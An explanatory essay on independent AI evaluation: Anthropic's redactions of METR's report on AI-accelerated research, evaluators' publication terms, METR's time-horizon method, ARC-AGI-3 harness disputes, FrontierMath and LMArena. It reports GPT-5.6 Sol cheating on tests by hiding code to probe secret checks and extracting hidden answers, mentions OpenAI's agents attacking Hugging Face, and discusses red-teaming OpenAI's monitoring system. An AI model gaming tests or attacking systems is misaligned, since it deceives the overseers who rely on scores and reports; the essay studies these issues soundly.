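Listing what was redacted helps readers a good deal and burdens the company very little. After METR's evaluation of GPT-5, METR staff member Lucas Sato wrote on a forum that the redactions covered details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report. He said none of them affected METR's conclusions.

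### Eleven weeks of Anthropic's data

Redaction mattered far more in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. If the effect is large, dangerous capabilities could appear suddenly, before anyone has prepared for them.

The work ran from 12 August to 29 October. Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it could see, which includes the scores of unreleased models, historical data on algorithmic efficiency, computing power used in training, headcount, lines of code, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also conducted about 15 interviews. It met frequently with the two Anthropic researchers it considered best informed on the subject, who also collected data and did some of the analysis.

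METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' capabilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. The clearest published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

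The wider range of 1.3 to 3 reflects doubts that the index's interval leaves out. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow in its early years, which would make any later pace look fast. But METR also thought it might be giving too little weight to signs that some growth rates had recently risen again.

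METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's estimate, again highly uncertain, that AI use accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would have moved at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help, and AI raised that to 2 times. Most of this help came from AI assisting researchers, and comparatively little from AI working alone.

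Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that with a model called Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and because a faster employee doesn't make the whole company equally fast. METR (2026) had raised a similar problem in its May review of an Anthropic risk report, citing its earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers from such surveys.

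The 12-fold and twofold figures could both be right. Suppose staff work takes up 55% of the time on a research project, and waiting for experiments takes up the other 45%. If AI makes the staff work 12 times as fast and the waiting stays the same, the project takes about half as long. The polls are therefore consistent with METR's estimate but don't confirm it.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress over the next 12 months, such as shortages of data or computing power, and found no evidence of significant ones. It wasn't confident in this finding because its view had changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail.

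### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything in it that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks and the detailed description of the data METR had seen. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that the redactions also limited METR's ability to give more detailed estimates of the acceleration. Anthropic could therefore make METR's overall conclusions vaguer, although it could not stop METR from publishing them.

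METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on that material. The published version includes a table of important evidence that marks what METR could and couldn't discuss. According to METR's explanation, which uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reprints in German, the table or other passages cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions. METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

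Much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to interpret it as a whole. METR therefore acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal for a question this important.

How much readers lose to redaction depends on the claim. Anthropic had already published estimates of its own pace. About six weeks before METR's report, the company's document on Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5, and its later document on Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's index figure was higher mainly because it included newer, unreleased models. A reader willing to take the company's word could therefore have arrived at a similar pace without METR. METR mostly added a judgement about what caused the acceleration and whether anything was likely to stop it, and the missing pages matter most for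 assessing that judgement.

### Four reasons to believe a redacted report

A reader who accepts METR's conclusions is probably relying on an argument like this:

1. METR is competent to interpret the evidence.
2. METR is reporting its judgement honestly.
3. METR was free to object if the redactions made its report misleading.
4. METR saw enough of the relevant evidence.
5. Therefore, its conclusions are probably right, even though readers can't check them.

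The argument works only if all four premises are true. If a reader gives each one a 90% chance and treats them as independent, the chance that all four are true is 66%. METR could still be right if one premise were false, but the reader would have less reason to think so.

METR's treatment of the staff polls suggests it is competent, since a careless evaluator would have put the 12-fold figure in the headline. Its changing view of the bottlenecks is less reassuring, because another week of data might have changed it again. Team members also disagreed, and the doubling is the view of most of those who worked on the project. METR looks well qualified to measure how fast Anthropic has been going, but it is doubtful that anyone is well qualified to predict how that pace will change next year.

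The result surprised METR, which is some evidence of its honesty. Its researchers had thought a marked acceleration unlikely, because research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on growing supplies of computing power, so they are less likely to have seen what they hoped for. However, an alarming finding does no harm to the reputation of an evaluator with METR's mission. METR also published its internal disagreement, which counts in its favour because a bare "twice as fast" would have got just as much attention.

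METR's contract gave it the freedom to object, and its May review shows that it will contradict Anthropic in public. But Anthropic gave METR a permanent place inside the company on 15 October, two weeks before this assessment ended, so METR had a good deal to lose. Such a relationship can affect a report without changing its conclusions. In their report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, Wijk and colleagues wrote that they were aware they might deter companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. That concern influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting, though they stood by their conclusions.

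The fourth premise is strong for some of METR's claims and weak for others. METR got most of the data it asked for, including sample tasks from the index. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive and kept some topics out of the interviews. This access was probably enough to measure the pace of progress. But to know that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, METR would ideally compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that didn't use AI, and no such company exists. METR thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025.

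It therefore seems reasonable to believe that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled and to treat the 80% as an informed guess. The finding on bottlenecks deserves the least weight, because METR had the least confidence in it and readers can see almost none of the evidence.

### Anthropic's defence

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on the day METR published, in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to form its conclusions, and accepted that Anthropic had redacted a lot and made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risks that worried METR.

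The roadmap argument is serious because a list of the research tasks that AI speeds up most would be very useful to a competitor that cared less about safety. But commercial and safety concerns justify removing the same pages, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have published if safety had been its only concern. For example, readers don't know whether the missing estimates were a more exact overall figure, which would hardly help a rival, or a breakdown by research area, which might.

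More people could read the full report without it being made public. Mowshowitz thinks Congress should subpoena it, a suggestion he takes from the journalist Kelsey Piper. A less dramatic option would be for a second evaluator to read it in confidence and say whether it agreed with METR's interpretation. Anthropic could also promise to release the redacted pages after a year or two, when they would presumably have lost most of their commercial value.

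Five days after METR's report, Anthropic accepted that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. METR's Ajeya Cotra had written that the company appeared to have crossed it already. In an amended share-sale filing dated 10 November, Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, and expressly not on what it had observed from current models. The policy counts both expected and observed speed-ups, so Anthropic could accept that it had met the threshold without accepting Cotra's assessment of its current position.

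Anthropic's decision gives METR's report some support, since the company has seen everything it removed. But the company was judging largely the same data as METR, and outsiders cannot tell whether METR's report changed its mind.

### Publication terms compared

The terms of the main arrangements differ more than the word "independent" suggests. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* gives the terms for Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator. The terms for Apollo Research come from its announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* gives the terms on which METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's monitoring system in the summer. Most of the other terms come from METR's own reports.

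| Arrangement (2026) | Conclusions | Evidence | Saying what was removed, and whether it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | No company could approve the public report | Each company approved the use of its non-public information | METR could do both |
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI had to approve the post | OpenAI had to approve the post | Not specified |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Broad summary only | OpenAI could redact sensitive information | Not independently |
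| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face attack | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | OpenAI could redact anything non-public | A statement at the top covered both |
| METR on acceleration at Anthropic | METR could publish overall conclusions | Anthropic could redact anything non-public | METR could do both |
| Anthropic, lowest tier (SecureBio) | Anthropic must approve | Anthropic must approve | Not specified |
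| Anthropic, middle tier | No approval needed | Anthropic can require redactions | Evaluators can challenge redactions publicly |
| Anthropic, highest tier (METR) | Anthropic has no veto | Anthropic can redact narrow categories fixed in advance | METR can challenge redactions publicly |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI can't seek a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may seek redactions, even of evidence behind conclusions | Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

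OpenAI's two summer projects with METR and Redwood overlapped but gave the evaluators different rights. In the monitoring project, which ran from 21 July to 11 August, OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose redactions, although they could in some earlier work and expected more openness in future. Readers of the summary therefore may not be told if something was left out, as in the left-hand column of the invented example.

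The Hugging Face investigation handled redaction much better. Wijk and colleagues put more than 100 extracts of the agents' raw reasoning into their private report, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases with curly brackets, so readers always know when they aren't seeing the original words.

Deciding whether a redaction matters takes judgement. In its pilot with four companies, METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies removed a number of interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and the report doesn't mark where. METR's summary statement was accurate by its own standard of relevance, but another evaluator might have used a different one.

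Anthropic's new terms for METR are the most generous in the table, and they are separate from the terms of the earlier acceleration assessment. Anthropic can now require redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. It is unclear whether the new terms would have kept much more of the acceleration report public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic also regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and a report on research speed contains many details of both.

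Transluce, another of OpenAI's assessors, can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, according to Mowshowitz. This is a large restriction, because a warning published after customers can use a model comes too late to affect its release. Goodfire, also an assessor, will publish some of what it learns.

### Apollo's rule on staff conversations

Apollo will publish two reports on OpenAI, one on what its training rewards and another on testing, internal use and whether OpenAI could detect a model working against it. Each will list the questions Apollo couldn't assess. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

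Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that one training run rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes. If Apollo can find the run in the training data, it no longer needs the engineer's word. If the records are missing or outside the scope of its review, it has to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. Should OpenAI refuse, readers would learn that it had declined to confirm something an employee said, and perhaps the general subject.

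The rule has sensible purposes. Employees misremember, and a single remark over lunch isn't good evidence of how a company trains its models. A formal attestation is also better evidence than an anonymous quotation, because a false attestation would embarrass OpenAI.

But when Apollo requests an attestation, OpenAI also learns that somebody talked, and in a small team it may be obvious who. After OpenAI's three dismissals, an engineer could reasonably decide to say nothing. The rule would work better if Apollo could bundle its requests, or ask about several things it already knew, so that no single request pointed to one person.

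### Material that never reaches the report

These rights all concern material a company removes from an evaluator's report, or from its own report before an evaluator reviews it. METR (2025) found Anthropic's redactions to its 2025 sabotage risk report justified on balance and accurately marked. For the next sabotage report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and again assessed the scope of the redactions and Anthropic's reasons for them.

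A company that writes its own report can also leave evidence out from the start instead of redacting it, which makes an evaluator's right to challenge redactions less useful. The section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report had no specific redactions for METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic only summarised. METR pointed this out in its updated review and said it had not examined whether leaving the material out was appropriate.

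### The negotiations of October 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more freedom to publish than they first offered them. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. As late as 5 October, they were asking for strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had reportedly progressed, and a week later it announced that it would have no veto over METR's findings.

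Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they publish. With new evaluators, it reserved the right to comment on reports and approve them. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice is to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. OpenAI had given METR and Redwood less freedom than this in the summer project on its monitoring system.

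To stop evaluators from carrying secrets to competitors, the companies discussed having employees watch the embedded teams at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. Anthropic's solution is to separate people within METR, so that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. This protects the secrets, but fewer colleagues can check the team's judgement.

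Having a company employee in the room would be a more serious problem, particularly during interviews, because an engineer is unlikely to criticise the monitoring team while somebody from OpenAI takes notes. In a proposal published on 14 October, METR asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about limits on access and redactions.

No law or common standard settled any of this. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that AI executives signed in late September, lists independent evaluation as one of four safety measures but doesn't specify how evaluators should do it. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding". A contract that Reuters saw bars evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Technology companies commonly impose such terms on firms they work with, but the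 terms have different consequences when the confidential information is evidence that a model is dangerous.

Evaluators had set out their own minimum conditions in a public letter in September, which more than 200 researchers signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They asked for independent control of their findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. Anthropic's two upper tiers largely meet the first condition, and Apollo's agreement partly meets it. Anthropic's lowest tier does not meet it, because the company still approves what the evaluator publishes.

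Protection from retaliation may be the hardest condition to write into a contract. A company can respect every publication right and still decline to renew an agreement, giving a good reason or none. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", even if no one says so. SecureBio is in this position now. It needs Anthropic's approval to publish its current review, and after the review Anthropic will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish.

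## Control over the test: scoring rules, conditions and secret questions

An evaluator with full access and freedom to publish still has to choose the tasks, the tools the model gets, the number of attempts and what counts as success. Any of these choices can change a score by more than the gap between competing models. Whoever makes them partly determines the result, even when everyone is honest.

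### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is a good example of this because METR explains its method in detail. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model spends on them, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

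METR first times people on each task. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. If three people succeed in one, two and four hours, the task counts as two hours long, compared with 2 hours 20 minutes using an ordinary average. Somebody who gives up after eight hours doesn't affect the figure, which may make the hardest tasks look shorter than they are. METR thinks its times are more likely to be too long than too short, because contractors lack the background knowledge of employees who do similar work every day.

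METR then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve to the successes and failures:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the time horizon, and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the curve uses logarithms, going from one hour to two is as big a step as going from eight to sixteen. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and P is one half. METR finds the values of h and b that best fit the results and reports h.

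A model with a horizon of two hours and b = 0.6 would complete about 77% of half-hour tasks and 23% of eight-hour ones. Real results are less smooth than the curve. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. It always succeeded at about a third of tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Many employers would want better odds than a coin toss. To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. The exponential term must then equal 1/0.8 − 1, or one quarter, so b(log₂ h − log₂ t) = ln 4, and

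t = h × 2^(−ln 4 / b)

For the two-hour model with b = 0.6, the exponent is about −2.31 and the 80% horizon is 24 minutes. A second model with the same two-hour horizon but b = 1 has an 80% horizon of 46 minutes. Ranking by 50% horizon would place the two models equal, although the second is more useful to anyone who needs reliable work.

At 99% reliability, the first model's horizon falls to about 36 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon for any model, because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

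### New tasks for old models

In January 2026 METR changed its set of tasks, and its estimates for existing models changed too. METR (2026) added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, bringing the total from 170 to 228. GPT-5's horizon rose 55%, from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. At the start of that month, AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with METR's David Rein, used Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes as its example. By the end of the month, METR's estimate was 5 hours 20 minutes.

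Most of the new estimates fell within the old margins of error, so the two sets of results were consistent. But estimates for older models had mostly fallen and those for newer models had mostly risen, which made progress look faster. Since 2023, horizons had doubled every 165 days on the old tasks, or 4.6-fold growth a year, and every 131 days on the new ones, or 6.9-fold. Starting from Opus 4.5, the old figures imply that models will reach a horizon of one working month, about 167 hours, in about 28 months, while the new figures imply 21. A government planning around the forecast would have over half a year less to prepare because METR had improved its test.

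METR attributes most of the change to the tasks and to random variation between runs. It says it had no rigid criteria for selecting tasks and that the new ones probably differ slightly in difficulty. It also switched from its own testing software to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed. This had a smaller effect, although GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly better on the old tasks in the old software.

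The human timings are weakest for the longest tasks, where they now matter most. METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31, but it had timed people on only five of them. It estimated the rest, which is understandable because paying several experts to spend days on each task is expensive. But this means that a horizon of many hours rests largely on estimates of how long the work would take people.

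The appearance of these figures on other sites doesn't confirm them. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, for example, takes its data directly from METR's analysis. METR publishes its analysis code and raw data, so outsiders can refit the curve, but they can't rerun the private tasks.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much can depend on one scoring rule. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests checked. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

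METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave the model a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the runs in which the model cheated raised the estimate to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success raised the estimate above 270 hours. The highest estimate was therefore more than 23 times the lowest, although all three came from the same runs of the same model.

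An invented example shows why the rule matters so much. A model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It cheats in six, solves three honestly and fails one. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 75% if the tester drops those six runs, and 90% if cheating counts as success. With b = 0.6, these rates correspond to horizons of about 7.5, 71 and 253 hours. The curve is so shallow that a moderate change in the success rate produces a large change in the horizon.

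METR's usual rule is sensible for anyone who wants to know how much honest work the model will deliver. But it probably understates what the model can do, because a model that cheats might have solved the task honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Dropping the runs with cheating could also skew the result, since the model may cheat mostly on the tasks it finds hardest, leaving the easier ones. Counting cheating as success is the least convincing choice for ordinary software work, because copying an answer isn't the same as working it out, but a security official might care about the model's ability to get at hidden files.

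METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It added that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often models cheat, so a tester can influence both the number of disputed runs and how they are scored. Closing the loopholes and running the model again would make a better test, though a capable model may then find new ones.

### The critics of the time horizon

The time horizon has an unusually large audience for a technical measure. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes it as a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*. Even Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calling it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI. Much of the criticism is about the conclusions this audience draws from the number.

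Soon after METR introduced the measure, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objected that many people had taken it as proof that AI would replace most workers within five years. METR's paper had predicted only that, if its results carried over to real software work, AI could within five years automate many software tasks that take people a month. METR's test tasks came mainly from software and related fields, where models were already strong. As a counterexample, the article cited ARC-AGI-2, visual puzzles that people often solved in minutes but models then almost always failed.

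This example is out of date. The *Results* list from ARC Prize, the nonprofit behind those puzzles, gives GPT-6.2 a score of 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026. The wider objection is still good, and METR largely agrees with it. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of work, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs, with less detailed data. METR found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. The statement that a model has "a ten-hour horizon" is therefore incomplete without "on METR's software tasks".

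Second Thoughts also criticizes the tasks as too tidy. METR had rated them for "messiness" on a 16-point scale. They averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Few if any seemed to require negotiating with a supplier or finding out what a colleague had meant. METR replies that its results were fairly consistent across the levels of messiness it could test, but it accepts that models did worse on messier tasks. It also found that their performance fell substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on an automatic scorer. The criticism about tidiness is the most damaging, because results on tidy tasks can't show how models would perform on much messier ones.

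Critics also object to the 50% success threshold, because few people would rely on work that is wrong half the time. METR answers that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates, so the choice makes little difference to the trend. That is enough for forecasters, but a manager deciding what to delegate today needs the 80% figure, which METR also publishes.

In 2026 the tasks started to become too easy for the models. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a notice that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Two of the three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were therefore far outside the range that METR trusts, and the confidence interval of the third extended well beyond it. The trend line is still a rough guide to how models improved up to early 2026, but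 it can't be used to settle disputes about the best models of December, which are the ones people most want to measure.

### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

A tester also has to decide how much help the model gets. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, puts models into small turn-based games without telling them the rules or the goal. To do well, a model has to explore, work out the goal, and remember what it has learned.

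In the summer, OpenAI and ARC Prize disagreed about whether a model should keep its earlier reasoning during the test. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI announced a score of 38.3% using its own software, which kept the reasoning and summarised older material when the record grew too long. ARC Prize defended its standard conditions as the fair way to compare companies.

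The two scores weren't comparable because, as Agentpedia points out, the 7.8% came from hidden tasks and the 38.3% from public ones. On the public tasks, the generic harness gave 13.3%, so OpenAI's settings multiplied the score by about three, not by five as the headline numbers suggested.

ARC Prize now tests some models both ways and labels the results. Its standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward any notes the model writes. The other, the provider adapter, uses the memory features that the developer built for its own model. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the provider adapter. With the adapter, it scored 96.7% even when ARC Prize set its reasoning effort to "none", so memory of earlier work mattered more than longer reasoning.

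| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Most of the figures for the newer models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. The 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from ARC Prize's own list, which evidently uses adapter scores, since it also shows the higher figure for Gemini 4 Argon. The choice of harness changes which model leads, with Anthropic's ahead by almost 11 points on the standard harness and OpenAI's ahead by about two with the adapter.

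OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, prominently featured the 99.9% score. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objected that the same model scored 62.7% in the benchmark's own software. ARC Prize had published both scores on launch day, so nobody had concealed the lower one, but a company will naturally advertise its higher score.

If capability means what a model can do when somebody makes a serious effort to get the best from it, 100% is the better figure for GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers, including criminals, can buy the model with its memory features, so a safety evaluator who reported only 70.3% would be describing a weaker system than the one in use.

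The adapter also seems closer to the conditions under which people took the test. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. But ARC Prize can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves, so it knows less about how the model reached its answers. OpenAI's own features are proprietary and out of reach of rival developers, but Google's model has since had an adapter too. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* is therefore only partly right to describe the adapter as proprietary and unavailable to rivals.

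The 70.3% figure instead measures how well the model copes when it has to decide for itself what to write down. This is a real skill, and a shared interface is useful for comparing companies, but it can still favour the model it suits best. The Decoder reports that the July dispute was partly about whether ARC Prize had used an older type of connection to OpenAI's models that lacked features already available for Anthropic's. Both numbers depend on the test setup as well as the model, so a reader who sees only one should ask for the other.

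The amount a tester spends is another test condition. ARC Prize's policy is to spend no more than $10,000 on any run with hidden tasks, but it lists costs of about $17,000 to $50,000 for GPT-6 Astra. A tester who had stopped at $10,000 might have published a much lower score.

### Secret questions

Even an accidental leak of test questions into training data can raise a score considerably. A model that can solve 40% of a test's questions without having seen them will score 55% if a quarter of the questions have leaked and it gets all of those right.

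Keeping the questions secret prevents leaks but makes the test harder to check. Outsiders can't see whether a question is ambiguous, the official answer is wrong, or the tester chose problems that suit one company's model. They have to trust the tester, just as they have to trust an evaluator whose evidence a company has redacted.

ARC Prize deals with this by dividing its tasks into three sets. Anyone can use the public set. The fully private set is for its competition, in which entrants hand over their programs and the winning ones can run offline, so the questions never have to leave the organisers. For commercial models ARC Prize uses a "semi-private" set, because OpenAI and Google don't hand over their models, so it has to send the questions to the companies' servers. It requires the companies to agree not to keep the data, but admits that some leakage is still possible. *ARC Prize 2025*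 (2026) explains that the organisation reports record scores only on the two hidden sets, to limit this kind of contamination.

ARC Prize also compares each model's results on public and hidden tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, where the two sets are about equally hard, it expects the scores to be within three percentage points of each other. A model that had memorised the public tasks would do noticeably worse on the hidden ones. The check fails if both sets have leaked equally, because the scores would still be close. ARC Prize's other protection is to release a new version of the test roughly every year.

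ARC Prize gives outsiders some help in judging the questions they can't see. For ARC-AGI-2, it kept only tasks that at least two members of the public had solved, which rules out most impossible tasks. It publishes replays of ARC-AGI-3 runs, and three outside academics review its methods, though not each result. AI companies are among its donors, but ARC Prize says no sponsor gets access to hidden tasks or a say in when results appear.

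Testers could easily do more. A tester could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the questions and answers before a test begins. This is a short code that would change if anyone altered them. Once the test is too old to be useful, the tester could release them, and anyone could confirm that they were the originals and look for mistakes. Readers would have to wait a year or two for this check, but knowing it was coming would give testers a good reason to be careful.

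### FrontierMath and the sponsor who had the answers

Secrecy protects a test only if the tester keeps the questions from the companies whose models it is measuring. In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of several hundred very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. The best models could solve fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had scored about 25%.

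On the same day, Epoch disclosed that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems did not know about this, and some learned of it from an online discussion in January 2025. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that Epoch's contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal.

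No evidence emerged that OpenAI had broken its promise. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test. Even without training on the problems, OpenAI could have used them to see which kinds of questions its model got wrong and what to train for, or to compare versions of the model and choose between them.

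Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, and it scored about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had reported. There were several innocent explanations for the gap, though some people took it as proof that OpenAI had cheated. OpenAI had let its model use much more computing power, and it had tested an earlier version of o3 on an earlier and smaller set of problems. In December it had also published a lower figure, close to Epoch's, for the model with less computing power. The 25% was apparently accurate, but for a system that customers couldn't buy. OpenAI had chosen the test conditions, and almost everybody repeated the number without mentioning them.

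In response, Epoch now discloses what OpenAI paid for and what it can see, and keeps the solutions to some of the original problems from OpenAI. When Epoch added a harder level, Tier 4, in 2025, it withheld 20 of the 48 unpublished problems from OpenAI. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro later solved 10 of those 20 problems, but only 5 of the 28 that OpenAI had seen. If OpenAI had been training on the problems it had seen, the model should have done better on those.

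This is strong reassurance about that model, and Epoch could give it only because it had insisted on withholding some of the problems. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on Tier 4, so the test can no longer distinguish between the best models. Whoever funds its successor will face the same questions about who can see the answers.

### The best of many tries

Developers can also gain an advantage by taking a test repeatedly and publishing only the best result. LMArena is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the answer they prefer. It turns the votes into ratings like those used for chess players. For several years, companies cited their models' positions on its leaderboard when announcing them.

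In April 2025 an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick took second place on LMArena. Meta had tuned this version for conversation and had not released it. When LMArena tested the released version, it came 32nd. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and changed its rules to make rankings reproducible.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues from Cohere and several universities published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which found that LMArena let some companies test many private versions of a model and reveal only the score of the one they chose. Meta had tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site's contests, while 83 open models had together received about 30%. In one of the paper's experiments, adding such data to a model's training raised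 the model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%.

A company that tests many variants and publishes only the highest rating inflates its score even if all the variants are equally good, because their ratings will differ slightly by luck. If the errors follow a bell curve, the highest of ten ratings will be 1.54 standard errors above the true score on average. With 27 variants, the average excess is about 2 standard errors.

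On LMArena's scale, a rating based on 3,000 votes between evenly matched models has a standard error of about 6 points. The highest-scoring of ten equally good variants would therefore look about 10 points better than it is. A 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of contests, a difference no user would notice, but it can move a model several places on a crowded leaderboard. Singh and colleagues showed the effect of luck by submitting two identical copies of one model, which ended up 17 points apart.

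LMArena replied that it had announced its policy on private testing in March 2024, that any developer could test models privately, and that submitting more models than another company didn't amount to special treatment. It disputed the paper's figures on open models. It also argued that choosing the best variant isn't a statistical trick, because variants really do differ, and compared it to pointing out that a star basketball player shoots better than the league average.

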